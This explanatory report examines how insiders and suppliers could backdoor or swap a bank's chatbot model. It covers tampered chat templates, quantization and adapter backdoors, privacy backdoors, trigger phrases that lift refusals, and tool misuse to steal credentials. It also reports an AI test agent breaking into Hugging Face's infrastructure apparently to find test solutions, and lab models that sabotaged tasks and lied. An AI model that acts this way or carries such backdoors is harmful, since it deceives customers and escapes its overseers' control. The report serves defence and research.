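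Poisoning a model's training data and swapping the model leave an investigator with different evidence. If somebody poisons the data, the backdoor is already in the model when the company approves it, so the hash is correct and there may be no clean version for comparison. After a swap, the company still has the approved model, and comparing it directly with the running model would expose the replacement.

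Poisoned examples, on the other hand, may remain in the company's files. Banerjee suggests that a company with a tamper-proof copy of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which could reveal the backdoor and its trigger. He expects this to be expensive, and the company may need to know what sort of behaviour to look for. The bank can't do this with model B, because the insider kept or deleted the training examples. A swap is therefore easier to discover than poisoned data but harder to explain, since the bank could establish that B is the wrong model and still not know what triggers its backdoor.

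IAPS's ranking makes sense for a company that trains its own models on enormous amounts of text. A bank that installs a finished model may have little training data for anyone to poison, and its own staff can introduce a backdoor more directly after the model is approved.

### Whether criminals could profit

IAPS leaves financially motivated criminals off its list of main attackers. It argues that they would earn more from ransomware, data theft or stealing a model's weights, and that the likely profit from tampering with a model doesn't justify the technical work. In its example, an attacker makes the language models that financial firms use for analysis favour certain securities, buys those securities, and profits if prices rise. IAPS considers this a poor prospect because nobody can predict how much a model's output will influence trades, regulators look for unusual market activity, and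 the attacker has to coordinate the purchases with the bias.

Most of those obstacles disappear if the chatbot can move money itself. Suppose the bank's chatbot can refund disputed charges of up to $200 without human approval. An accomplice types the trigger and model B grants the refund, so the scheme doesn't depend on a market reaction. Five hundred refunds of $200 would bring in $100,000. The criminals would choose when to start, and they could pay a specialist to train B and an employee to install it.

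IAPS also treats data theft as a more profitable alternative to attacking a model's integrity, but the two can overlap, because a backdoored chatbot with access to customer accounts could be used to steal the data.

There are still good reasons to doubt that many criminals would choose this route. Refunds leave records and go to identifiable accounts, and a fraud team would probably notice five hundred of them just under the limit. An employee who can replace a model on a bank's servers may also have simpler ways to steal, such as copying and selling customer records. IAPS gives no figures for the gains or the costs, so both sides of the argument rest on reasoning.

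IAPS's view seems right for a chatbot that only answers questions. It is much weaker for one that can make payments or change account details, if no separate system checks its decisions. The possible profit then depends on the limits the bank has set for the chatbot's tools, which vary greatly between companies.

### Two recorded incidents

Neither of the two best-documented cases of interference was a model swap, and IAPS describes swaps without citing an actual one.

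The first took place at the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In October 2024, the company said it had dismissed an intern in August. According to Futurism's translation of its statement, the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large language models. Wency Chen adds in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the team develops advertising technology and that ByteDance reported the intern to the intern's university and to industry associations.

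Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources and had used malicious code to disrupt training on more than 8,000 GPUs, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) also mentions a claim that the intern sat in meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance's statement doesn't confirm the motive or the method, and the company had an obvious interest in making the damage sound small. It did admit that a junior employee had deliberately interfered with model training. If the interference made the models in training perform worse, it fits IAPS's definition of model sabotage, though nothing in the statement suggests a backdoor.

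In the second incident, in May 2025, X's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI, the company that makes Grok, said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

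xAI's statement didn't identify the person or give a motive. Its promise about employees implies that one of them was responsible, but the widely repeated phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok's answer to a user's question, and Grok had no way to verify it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

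The May incident shows that a person could get past the controls on a major public chatbot and change its answers. The person tampered with the system prompt and left the approved model running. Unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, the change was easy to notice because the odd replies appeared in conversations on many topics.

Another Grok failure, in July 2025, should not count as an insider attack. NDTV's *We Deeply Apologise* reports xAI's explanation that a flawed update, live for 16 hours, had exposed the chatbot to extremist posts, which it then imitated. The fault lay in code that ran before messages reached the language model, and xAI said the model itself was not the cause. Users saw only the offensive replies, which a different model might equally have produced.

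### Stolen credentials and AI agents

An outsider who steals an employee's credentials can do much of what that employee could do. In IAPS's fictional scenario, spies first trick staff at an AI company into giving up access, then use it to study the company's data filters. At the bank, the thief would need the account of someone who can change the model storage, the configuration or the router. The logs would then record the change under an innocent employee's name. The thief probably knows less than a real insider about the bank's routines and the gaps in its monitoring, and so is more likely to log in at a strange hour or from an unfamiliar machine.

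An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, can have similar access. A bank might let one manage software updates, with permission to edit configurations and restart servers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat such agents as insiders. It defines insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that cause harm, intended or not. It focuses on US national security, where many rules on insiders refer only to "a person" and may therefore not cover AI agents.

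Pistillo and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which models sabotaged tasks, secretly gained access to restricted tools and lied about their actions. They caution that a model that behaves this way in a test won't necessarily do so in real use. IAPS says a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, might tamper with its successor's training. IAPS judged that the models of the time probably weren't capable enough to do this, but expected that to change soon.

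Somebody could use prompt injection to make an agent at the bank change the configuration and install model B, even if the agent had no goals of its own. For instance, they could put hostile text in a support ticket that the agent reads. The bank's records would show an authorised account making an ordinary change. To find out who was behind it, an investigator would also need a record of what the agent had read beforehand.

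## Tampered models and model files from outside suppliers

An insider who wants to replace model A can use a model that somebody else has tampered with as model B, instead of training one himself. He can download it and bring it into the bank as an ordinary update. A bank can also install a tampered model without any insider's involvement, because companies often get models from someone other than the developer.

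### From the developer to the bank

A model's developer usually publishes it at full precision. Other people, many of them volunteers, compress the weights and pack them into formats that particular software can load. Others copy the result, perhaps adjust it for a language or a task, and upload it again. They share these files through public repositories, the largest of which belongs to Hugging Face. A company looking for a model there may find dozens of versions under similar names.

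The most common format for compressed models is GGUF, which holds the weights, the tokenizer, the settings and the chat template in a single file. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, about 89.5% of the compressed models there. Anyone who handles a file on its way to the bank can alter it. Verma and Patel write in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that publishers rarely sign their models and that hardly anyone enforces hash checks. They work for Trend Micro, which sells products for this problem, but the chat-template study describes the same gap and adds that users treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

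Importing a model suits an insider who lacks the skill or computing power to train one, and it also gives him an excuse. If the bank finds out that he downloaded a popular file from a public website, he looks careless, and the bank may just replace the model and give him a warning. He can hardly call it an accident if he trained model B and installed it himself. An investigator would want to know why he chose that version over the developer's own, whether he followed the usual procedure for new models, and whether he had any connection with the uploader.

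The insider gives up some control in return. Unless he or an accomplice uploaded the model, the backdoor may not do what he wants, and he may not know its trigger. None of the cases below involves an insider, so this account of his motives is an inference.

If the tampered file arrives before the bank's acceptance tests and passes them, it becomes the approved model. The bank then has the same problem as with poisoned training data, except that the developer may still have a clean copy.

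### PoisonGPT

The company Mithril Security gave an early demonstration in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin. It answered other questions much as before.

They used a published technique called Rank-One Model Editing, which adds a small correction to one of the model's tables of weights, W:

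W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are two lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table made by multiplying every number in u by every number in v. Roughly, v responds when the model is processing the chosen subject, and u pushes the output towards the new fact. The trigger is therefore a topic, and it isn't well hidden, since anyone who asks about the moon landing will set it off.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI". Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original model's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen deals with toxic language, which the edit was unlikely to affect. A quiz on space history could have exposed the model at once. But benchmarks can easily miss such an edit, since one wrong answer among thousands barely changes the score.

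Huynh and Hardouin do not report any real victims of the demonstration. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced that the model was malicious.

Huynh and Hardouin also explain that a user can't check a model by retraining it, because randomness in the hardware and software produces different weights even with the same data and code. Retraining a large model would usually cost too much anyway. Mithril was developing a tool to certify where models came from, so it had a commercial reason to stress these problems.

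### Abandoned publisher names

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found a way to deliver a malicious model under a correctly spelled name, so a careful reader cannot detect it by looking for a missing letter. Both work for Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano found that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register its name. In their example, an invented company publishes a model for finding cavities in dental images. If the company deletes its account, programs that request the model start to fail, and somebody may investigate. An attacker who registers the company's old name and uploads a model under the model's old name can make those programs work again, but they will load the attacker's model.

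A transfer of ownership gives even less warning. Suppose another firm buys the dental company and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so customers' programs keep working after the old account is gone. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, without any interruption or change to the customers' code.

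Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both offered models whose publishers no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. After deployment, they had access to the environment where the model ran. On Google's service, this was a container with limited access to the rest of the system. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without a publisher and blocks their deployment. They warn that anyone who fetches models by name alone is still at risk, and that thousands of open-source projects contain names an attacker could register.

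The uploads in these tests carried malware, which security software might detect. The same route could deliver a model with a backdoor in its weights, which would not open a suspicious connection. The old advice to verify the publisher is also less useful here, because the name on the page is the same one the bank verified. An insider who knows which names the bank's software requests could exploit an abandoned one without touching the bank's systems, so the bank's change logs would have no record of it.

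OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that experts advise pinning each model to a specific commit (one exact recorded version) and keeping copies in trusted storage. A pinned request should fail if the attacker's upload doesn't contain that version. Pinning doesn't protect a bank if the first copy it downloaded was already compromised.

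### Two incidents in 2026

In May 2026, researchers found a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the impostor copied the real model's description almost word for word, but added a program that downloaded and ran an infostealer (malware that collects passwords and other private data) on Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated. The attack used malware rather than a backdoored model, but it suggests that a high download count is poor evidence of safety, and that an insider could cite one to defend his choice of model.

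In the second incident, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's own production infrastructure, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of a later, more detailed timeline, which traces the intrusion to an agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and that had apparently gone looking for the solutions to the test.

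An intruder able to alter the models on Hugging Face might reach many companies at once. In its first notice, in July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users) and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. In a later summary, it said the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. It said no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

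The agent did gain permission to change some of the company's source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes there and that published packages matched their expected hashes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against confusing write access with making a change. The review's findings are Hugging Face's own, and noze listed independent forensic confirmation as still outstanding. On the published evidence, the intrusion is not a case of tampered models reaching users.

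### How a chat-template backdoor works

All the attacks described so far need either altered weights or a program that runs on the victim's computer. The attack in the chat-template study, by Ariel Fogel, Omer Hofman and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, needs neither. The attacker downloads a GGUF file, replaces the chat template inside it, leaves the weights unchanged and uploads the file again.

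The change adds fewer than ten lines to a program that can be hundreds of lines long. The altered template checks whether the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase. If it doesn't, the template produces the same text as the original. If it does, the template adds hidden instructions before the bank's own system prompt. Models learn to treat text in that position as authoritative, so the model follows the hidden instructions as it would the bank's. Neither the customer nor a bank that logs only messages and replies will see the added text, but a log of the complete text given to the model would contain it.

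Fogel and colleagues chose triggers that users might well type by themselves, such as a polite request for precision, so the victim sets off the backdoor without any help from the attacker. Such triggers are more likely to come up in testing than the rare ones an attacker would pick to avoid detection. If a phrase appears in one test prompt in a thousand, 5,000 independent prompts have a better than 99% chance of including it at least once. The testers would still have to notice that the answer was wrong.

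### Wrong answers and planted links

The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They asked each model factual questions under four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. Each condition had 500 questions, for 36,000 answers in all. The hidden instructions were to give plausible but incorrect answers.

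| Model family | Correct answers, original template, no trigger | Correct answers, altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Average accuracy therefore fell from about 90% to 15%. One of the largest models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, got 0.2% right. In the two other conditions, where either the phrase or the altered template was missing, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. It changed by 6 points for GPT-OSS, probably because of the phrase itself, since the altered template gives the model the same text as the original when the phrase is absent.

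The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the altered template replied that the father wanted his son to be a doctor. The correct answer is the priesthood, but most readers would have no reason to doubt the model's reply.

In a second experiment, the hidden instructions were to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, models did so in 90% of triggered answers when the address was to appear openly, 81% when it was to be hidden in text that a web page doesn't display, and 67% when it was to be encoded. Mainly the larger models succeeded at encoding it. No model produced the address under the other three conditions.

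Three of the models also ran on four inference engines, a type of serving software, with success rates that differed by less than 5% on average from those on the main engine. The small difference is unsurprising because every engine runs the template before the model receives any input. Fogel and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions more faithfully tended to be easier to exploit, though they don't claim to have shown causation. If the pattern holds, a bank that upgrades to a more capable model could make a bad template more effective.

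### Experiments with agents

The same researchers ran 3,868 episodes, each a single attempt at a task, with tool-using AI agents. They used two public test suites, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

On AgentDojo, which accounted for 2,268 of the episodes, the trigger made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task 68.9% of the time and Mistral-8B 60.9% of the time. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B carried out the task in only 19.2% of triggered episodes. In most of the episodes where the attack failed, the model's written reasoning dealt only with the user's task or used up the available tokens before the model could act. The researchers regard this as a side effect of how the model reasons rather than a safety feature, so a bank shouldn't rely on it.

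On Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B chose the attacker's tool in 83.0% of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5%, but it also chose that tool in 17.2% of episodes with a clean template, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of the 33.5%.

Defences against prompt injection made little difference. Many of them mark or separate text from outside sources so that the model treats it as data, but the model treats the template's instructions as part of its operator's prompt. Two of the defences left Mistral-8B's rate at 78.7% and 82.0%. A third, which warned the model about injected instructions, cut the rate to 36.2% but also reduced the agent's success at legitimate tasks to zero.

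Two smaller demonstrations used complete applications. In the first, a shopping agent encountered the trigger in the wording of a checkout form. It sent the buyer's name, address and card details to a server, then completed the purchase normally. This happened in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. In the second, a programming agent added a hostile script to a web application when the developer asked for a version fit for release. The researchers ran five trials with the trigger and five without. The card details were fake, and all the stolen data went to the researchers' own machines. The demonstrations show that the attack can work in a full application, but with so few trials they give little evidence of how reliably it works.

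### Scanners and template comparisons

The researchers uploaded several such files to Hugging Face to see whether the repository would catch them, and later removed them. The site's scanners, which look for known malware, unsafe code that runs on loading and other weaknesses in model files, raised no warning. The scanners worked as designed, but none of them evaluated the instructions a template would give a model. The researchers published a screenshot of one completed scan, for a backdoored version of Microsoft's Phi-4.

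The researchers had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, the company replied that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, answered that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the study came out.

Running the template in a sandbox, which restricts what its code can do to the computer, does not stop a chat-template backdoor. The backdoor only checks for a phrase and adds text, and ordinary templates do both. Sandboxing does help against templates that run hostile code on the machine. In 2024, engineers fixed a flaw that allowed this kind of attack in a popular program for running models.

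A bank can, however, read a template, though it can't read billions of weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one the developer published, which would reveal an added condition. But companies often have good reasons to edit their templates, such as adding safety rules, and those edits would also show up as differences. Having someone review every difference seems reasonable for one bank with a handful of models, but it isn't practical for a repository with thousands of distinct templates.

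The researchers therefore also propose an automatic scanner that looks for suspicious combinations, such as a check for a particular phrase followed by new instructions to the model. The scanner would have flagged both poisoned files they considered, but they concede that a capable attacker could disguise the pattern.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

A supplier can also publish weights that behave well until somebody compresses them by *quantization*, which in effect rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this attack in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024).

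Suppose compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well again, but keeps each weight within that range. The published model passes its tests, but when a customer compresses it, all its weights round to the same values as those of the misbehaving version.

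This first attack relied on compression methods for which the attacker can calculate those ranges in advance. GGUF methods are more complicated because they base the rounding scale on groups of weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) extended the attack to GGUF by using rounding errors to estimate how far each weight could safely move. The laboratory tests covered insecure code, planted content and refusals of harmless requests.

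Compressing the model activates this kind of backdoor, so the harmful behaviour may then appear in every conversation, without a trigger phrase. That makes the backdoor easier to find if the bank tests the compressed model. A bank that tests only the full-precision version before compressing it for its servers will miss the harmful behaviour. The engineer who compressed the model will have done nothing wrong, which again helps an insider who recommended it. An attacker could also combine the two methods so that the compressed model misbehaves only when a phrase appears, and ordinary tests of the compressed version could then miss the backdoor too.

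### Adapters and system prompts

An adapter changes a model in much the same way as the PoisonGPT edit. The common type known as LoRA adds a correction BA to a table of weights W, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but an adapter of width 8 needs only 65,536 to alter it. Since PoisonGPT's correction has a width of 1, somebody could in principle distribute the same false claim as an adapter for the genuine GPT-J.

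The original weights file on disk does not change, so its hash is still correct. Some companies run several adapters on one copy of the weights. If the bank had one adapter for complaints and another for mortgages, an insider could replace the complaints adapter with a backdoored one without affecting mortgage customers.

A changed system prompt can have similar effects even though the approved model stays in place, as it did in the Grok incident of May 2025. Fogel and colleagues cite Guo and Cai (2025), who showed that an attacker who controls a deployment could influence a model persistently through the system prompt alone. An outsider would have to break in to get that control, but some insiders already have it. A prompt can even contain its own trigger, such as an instruction to act differently when a customer mentions a certain subject, but anyone who opens the prompt can read the instruction.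 However, some organisations put their system prompt inside the chat template, and a reviewer who checks only the usual settings page would miss a second prompt there.

A bank that compares only the weights with the developer's release would therefore find a match even if somebody had changed the template, an adapter or the system prompt. In a compression attack by the original publisher, the full-precision weights would match too. The bank has to check everything that shapes the chatbot's answers, in the form in which it runs. GGUF makes this slightly easier because one hash covers the weights and the template in the file. But if the file comes from a re-uploader, a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed it since the re-uploader published it.

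## Attacks that a backdoored chatbot makes possible later

An insider who can replace the bank's model can already do harm without replacing it. He may be able to copy customer records or shut down a server. Swapping in a backdoored model is useful to him only if it lets him do things he can't do with his own login.

A backdoored model can stay in service after the insider who installed it loses his access. When an employee leaves a bank, the bank closes his accounts and changes the passwords he knew, but it has no reason to change the model. The former employee can still reach it through the chat window, like any customer.

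The insider also acts with the chatbot's permissions, which may be wider than his own. An engineer who looks after model storage may not be allowed to read accounts or approve refunds, but the chatbot routinely does both. The database log would show a request from the chatbot, with nothing to connect it to the engineer.

The insider can give or sell the backdoor's trigger to an accomplice who has never had access to the bank's systems, and he can be abroad when the accomplice uses it. The result may pass for an ordinary mistake, since language models make many of them. If the chatbot handles 50,000 messages a day and gets one in 500 wrong, it already makes 100 errors a day, and five more caused by the backdoor won't stand out.

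The harm B can do depends mostly on what the bank has connected it to. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its readers. One with tools can also change accounts, and one whose conversations become training data can affect the bank's future models.

### False advice and planted links

This attack requires only that the customer trust the chatbot. When the trigger appears, the backdoored model tells the customer something false, steers them towards a particular product, or gives them a link to a fake login page. In laboratory tests, altered chat templates produced both wrong answers and planted links most of the time.

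Biased recommendations are harder to recognise than false facts. Ye and Li describe an attack on a shopping chatbot's knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as customers and products. An attacker from Company X deletes the facts about a rival's products and inserts praise for Company X's own. A backdoored response module could make the same biased recommendations without any change to the knowledge graph.

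A bias that is always present is fairly easy to find. IAPS considers systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can uncover it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. The same should hold for a bank's chatbot. If model A recommends a certain fund in 50% of suitable conversations and model B does so in 60%, asking each model about 400 questions would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. An attacker can make the bias appear only after a rare trigger, but then it affects few customers.

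Ordinary software can limit some of the damage. A program can delete every web address that isn't on the bank's list, and it can fill in balances and fees from the bank's records so that the model never writes them. Bad advice is harder to stop because no simple program can detect it. The bank could restrict the chatbot to approved wording on investments or pass those questions to a person, but either would remove much of the reason for having a chatbot.

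### Refusals that lapse for whoever knows the trigger

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. A bank's chatbot might refuse to explain how the fraud checks work or to write a convincing scam letter. An attacker who controls the training can teach B to comply with such requests when the trigger is present and refuse them as usual otherwise.

A backdoor that lets the attacker decide later what to ask for is more flexible than one with a single planned response. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes an extreme version, in which a password removes all of a model's restrictions and makes it follow whatever instructions come next. If other models monitor the first one, the password might make them cooperate with the attacker too. The paper presents this as a forecast about much more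 capable AI and reports no experiment. The closest case outside a laboratory is Pliny the Liberator's reported backdoor in DeepSeek R1.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows how selectively a model can drop its refusals. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to encourage users who expressed extreme views to act on them, even violently, if doing so would benefit one particular politician, and to refuse in similar conversations where that condition was not met.

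Each model did what its trainers wanted in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition. In 200 similar conversations that didn't meet it, the models behaved the same way only 1.5% to 2.5% of the time. The refusals in the training data kept this second rate low. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on examples of encouragement succeeded somewhat more often, 77% of the time, but it also encouraged the user in 22% of conversations where it should have refused. Another language model scored the replies and tended to count slightly too many as encouragement.

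In this experiment, a particular kind of user triggers the backdoor, so people can set off the behaviour without knowing it exists. Training a model to respond to a secret password should be easier, and Lamerton and Roger's test of a fixed phrase supports this.

A swap can remove the model's refusals because they are in the weights, so the bank needs a safeguard outside the model, such as a separate filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it. The filter should come from a different supplier, and different staff should run it, or the same insider could tamper with both the filter and the model. The bank shouldn't rely on refusals to protect customer data. It should prevent the chatbot from retrieving another customer's records, so that no password can make it reveal them.

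### Leaked prompts and conversations

A backdoored model can repeat anything it reads in its replies. It reads the system prompt with every message, so a trigger could make it recite the prompt to a stranger. Keeping passwords and confidential rules out of the prompt prevents them from leaking this way.

Other customers' conversations are less exposed. A language model doesn't retain text from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software stores it and supplies it again. B could leak other customers' conversations only if it has access to stored copies or somebody has trained it on them.

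### Data stolen through later training

A bank may fine-tune its chatbot, or train it further, on past conversations with customers. If an insider has already swapped the original model for a backdoored one, this training can store those conversations in a form the insider can recover.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, gave an early and unusually exact demonstration. They edited a pretrained model so that some of its units, the small calculators that make up the network, worked as traps for training examples. A unit takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight from a list w, adds the results and then adds one more number, b. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Feng and Tramèr chose the weights so that each trap would give a positive output only rarely. When an example x̂ does set off the trap, training changes the weights as follows:

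change in w = −ηg · x̂

change in b = −ηg

Here η (eta) is the size of the training step, and g measures how strongly the loss depends on the unit's output. Dividing the change in the weights by the change in b gives x̂, which is the training example. Suppose the example is the numbers 0.3 and 0.7, and ηg is 0.2. The two weights change by −0.06 and −0.14, and b changes by −0.2. Anyone who knows the original weights and can read the new ones can recover 0.3 and 0.7 by dividing −0.06 and −0.14 by −0.2.

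Further training would normally overwrite the stored example. To prevent this, Feng and Tramèr designed the traps so that storing an example also switches the unit off. If g is positive and large enough, the unit outputs zero for every later input, and training no longer changes its weights. If g has the wrong sign, the unit stays on and later examples usually corrupt the stored one.

Researchers recovered dozens of training examples from backdoored versions of BERT and of ViT, a model that classifies images. They assumed that the victim retrains all the weights to build a classifier, and left adapters for future work. To recover examples from models like these, the attacker also needs to read the finished weights, which a former employee probably can't do. An attacker who sees only the model's answers could still establish whether a given record was in the training data, and the researchers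 recovered whole examples from simple networks this way.

The traps also weaken *differential privacy*, a common protection that adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can influence the result. Developers often choose a weak setting because they expect real attacks to fall well short of the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr's attack came close to that worst case, so a weak setting gives little assurance to someone who doesn't trust the starting model.

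Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a backdoor that makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data. If a bank trains a chatbot on conversations with people behind on their loans, an attacker who can tell that someone's record was in the data learns that the person was in debt. The paper recommends that developers publish checksums, which are hashes used to check files, to make it harder for an attacker to pass off an altered copy as the original.

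### Recovering customers' questions through the chat window

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require seeing the fine-tuned model's weights. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating a question from its training data. This behavior generalizes, so after a company fine-tunes the model on private conversations, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from those conversations.

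The attack depends on the training loss including the user's question as well as the reply. The formula given earlier for training a chatbot counts only the reply, but several common training programs, including a popular one from Hugging Face, count both by default. This pushes the model to memorise what users wrote as well as how to answer them.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, either general or from a set that included finance questions. More than 99% of the questions were absent from the data the attacker used to plant the backdoor. In the most successful test under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew how the questions began.

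Those are the best results, and smaller models leaked less. One score measured how closely the extracted text matched real questions. On the set with finance questions, the backdoor raised that score from about 24 to 48 for the largest model and from about 9 to 20 for the smallest. The largest model's result on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 79.6 to 79.9, so a bank's acceptance tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

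An insider could put such a model into the bank's registry shortly before the next round of fine-tuning, resign, and collect the questions through the public chatbot. Customers' questions are the sensitive part of a conversation because they include names, amounts and descriptions of people's troubles.

Zhang and colleagues tried several defences, including a search for models that are suspiciously good at reciting their training data, longer fine-tuning and differential privacy. None worked well without making the model much less useful. Because the attack depends on memorised questions, a simpler measure would be to calculate the loss on replies alone. That should remove most of the pressure to memorise, but this is inferred from how the attack works and would need testing. Deleting names and account numbers before training makes any leak less serious. Limiting how many messages one user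 can send would also help, since the attacker has to sample many replies.

### Misuse of tools and accounts

If B has tools, it can act on the bank's systems, for instance by reading a record or refunding a charge. The chat-template study showed that a backdoor can make agents perform an attacker's task.

The trigger doesn't have to come from the person using the chatbot. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data, describes two earlier attacks. In BadAgent, from 2024, the trigger could be in the user's message or in material the agent read while working. In SilentCall, from 2026, agents behaved correctly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year. From then on, whenever they made a legitimate tool request, they added another that sent login credentials to the attacker. This happened in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the visible replies never mentioned it.

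If a model's backdoor is set to activate in a chosen year, a bank that tested the model before then would not see the behaviour, however many questions it asked, unless its testers thought to set the clock forward.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal that steals stored information about users. When the conversation reaches a trigger topic, the agent retrieves what it has stored about the user and sends it out in what looks like a normal search request. The attacker controls the response to that request and can use it to steer the conversation so that the user reveals more in later turns.

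Attacks through tools are in one respect easier to stop than bad advice, because every tool request has to pass through software that the bank controls, even though the customer may see nothing. SilentCall's developers found that monitoring these requests could detect the attack. An extra request to an unfamiliar address is suspicious even to someone who doesn't know about backdoors.

Permissions can prevent a bad request that monitoring would only detect. Ye and Li give the example of a home assistant app that monitors the temperature but also has permission to open the windows, so a burglar who controls the app can open them at night. They recommend granting permissions narrowly. They also describe ContexIoT, a program that asks the user to approve a sensitive action in circumstances the user hasn't authorised before, such as opening a window while everyone is asleep.

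Limits on money work in the same way. If the bank lets the chatbot approve at most $5,000 in refunds a day across all customers, and staff review the refunds every week, B can't give away more than $35,000 between reviews. The bank can calculate that figure without knowing whether the chatbot has a backdoor. IAPS calls this general approach *AI control*: blocking a model's harmful actions while it runs, since nobody may ever be certain the model is sound.

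### One attack through the bank's modules

Suppose an accomplice sends a customer one cent and puts the trigger in the payment reference. The database module stores the reference with the rest of the transaction. A week later, the customer asks the chatbot about her recent payments. The software looks them up and passes them, including the trigger, to B in the response module, although the customer has typed nothing unusual.

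The backdoored model then sends the database a request to replace the customer's phone number with one the accomplice controls, so that the bank's security codes go there. The model's reply to the customer lists her payments correctly, but adds that the bank has noticed a suspicious login and links to a page for confirming her password. The reply appears in the bank's own app, under the bank's name. If she enters her password on that page, the accomplice has both her password and her security codes.

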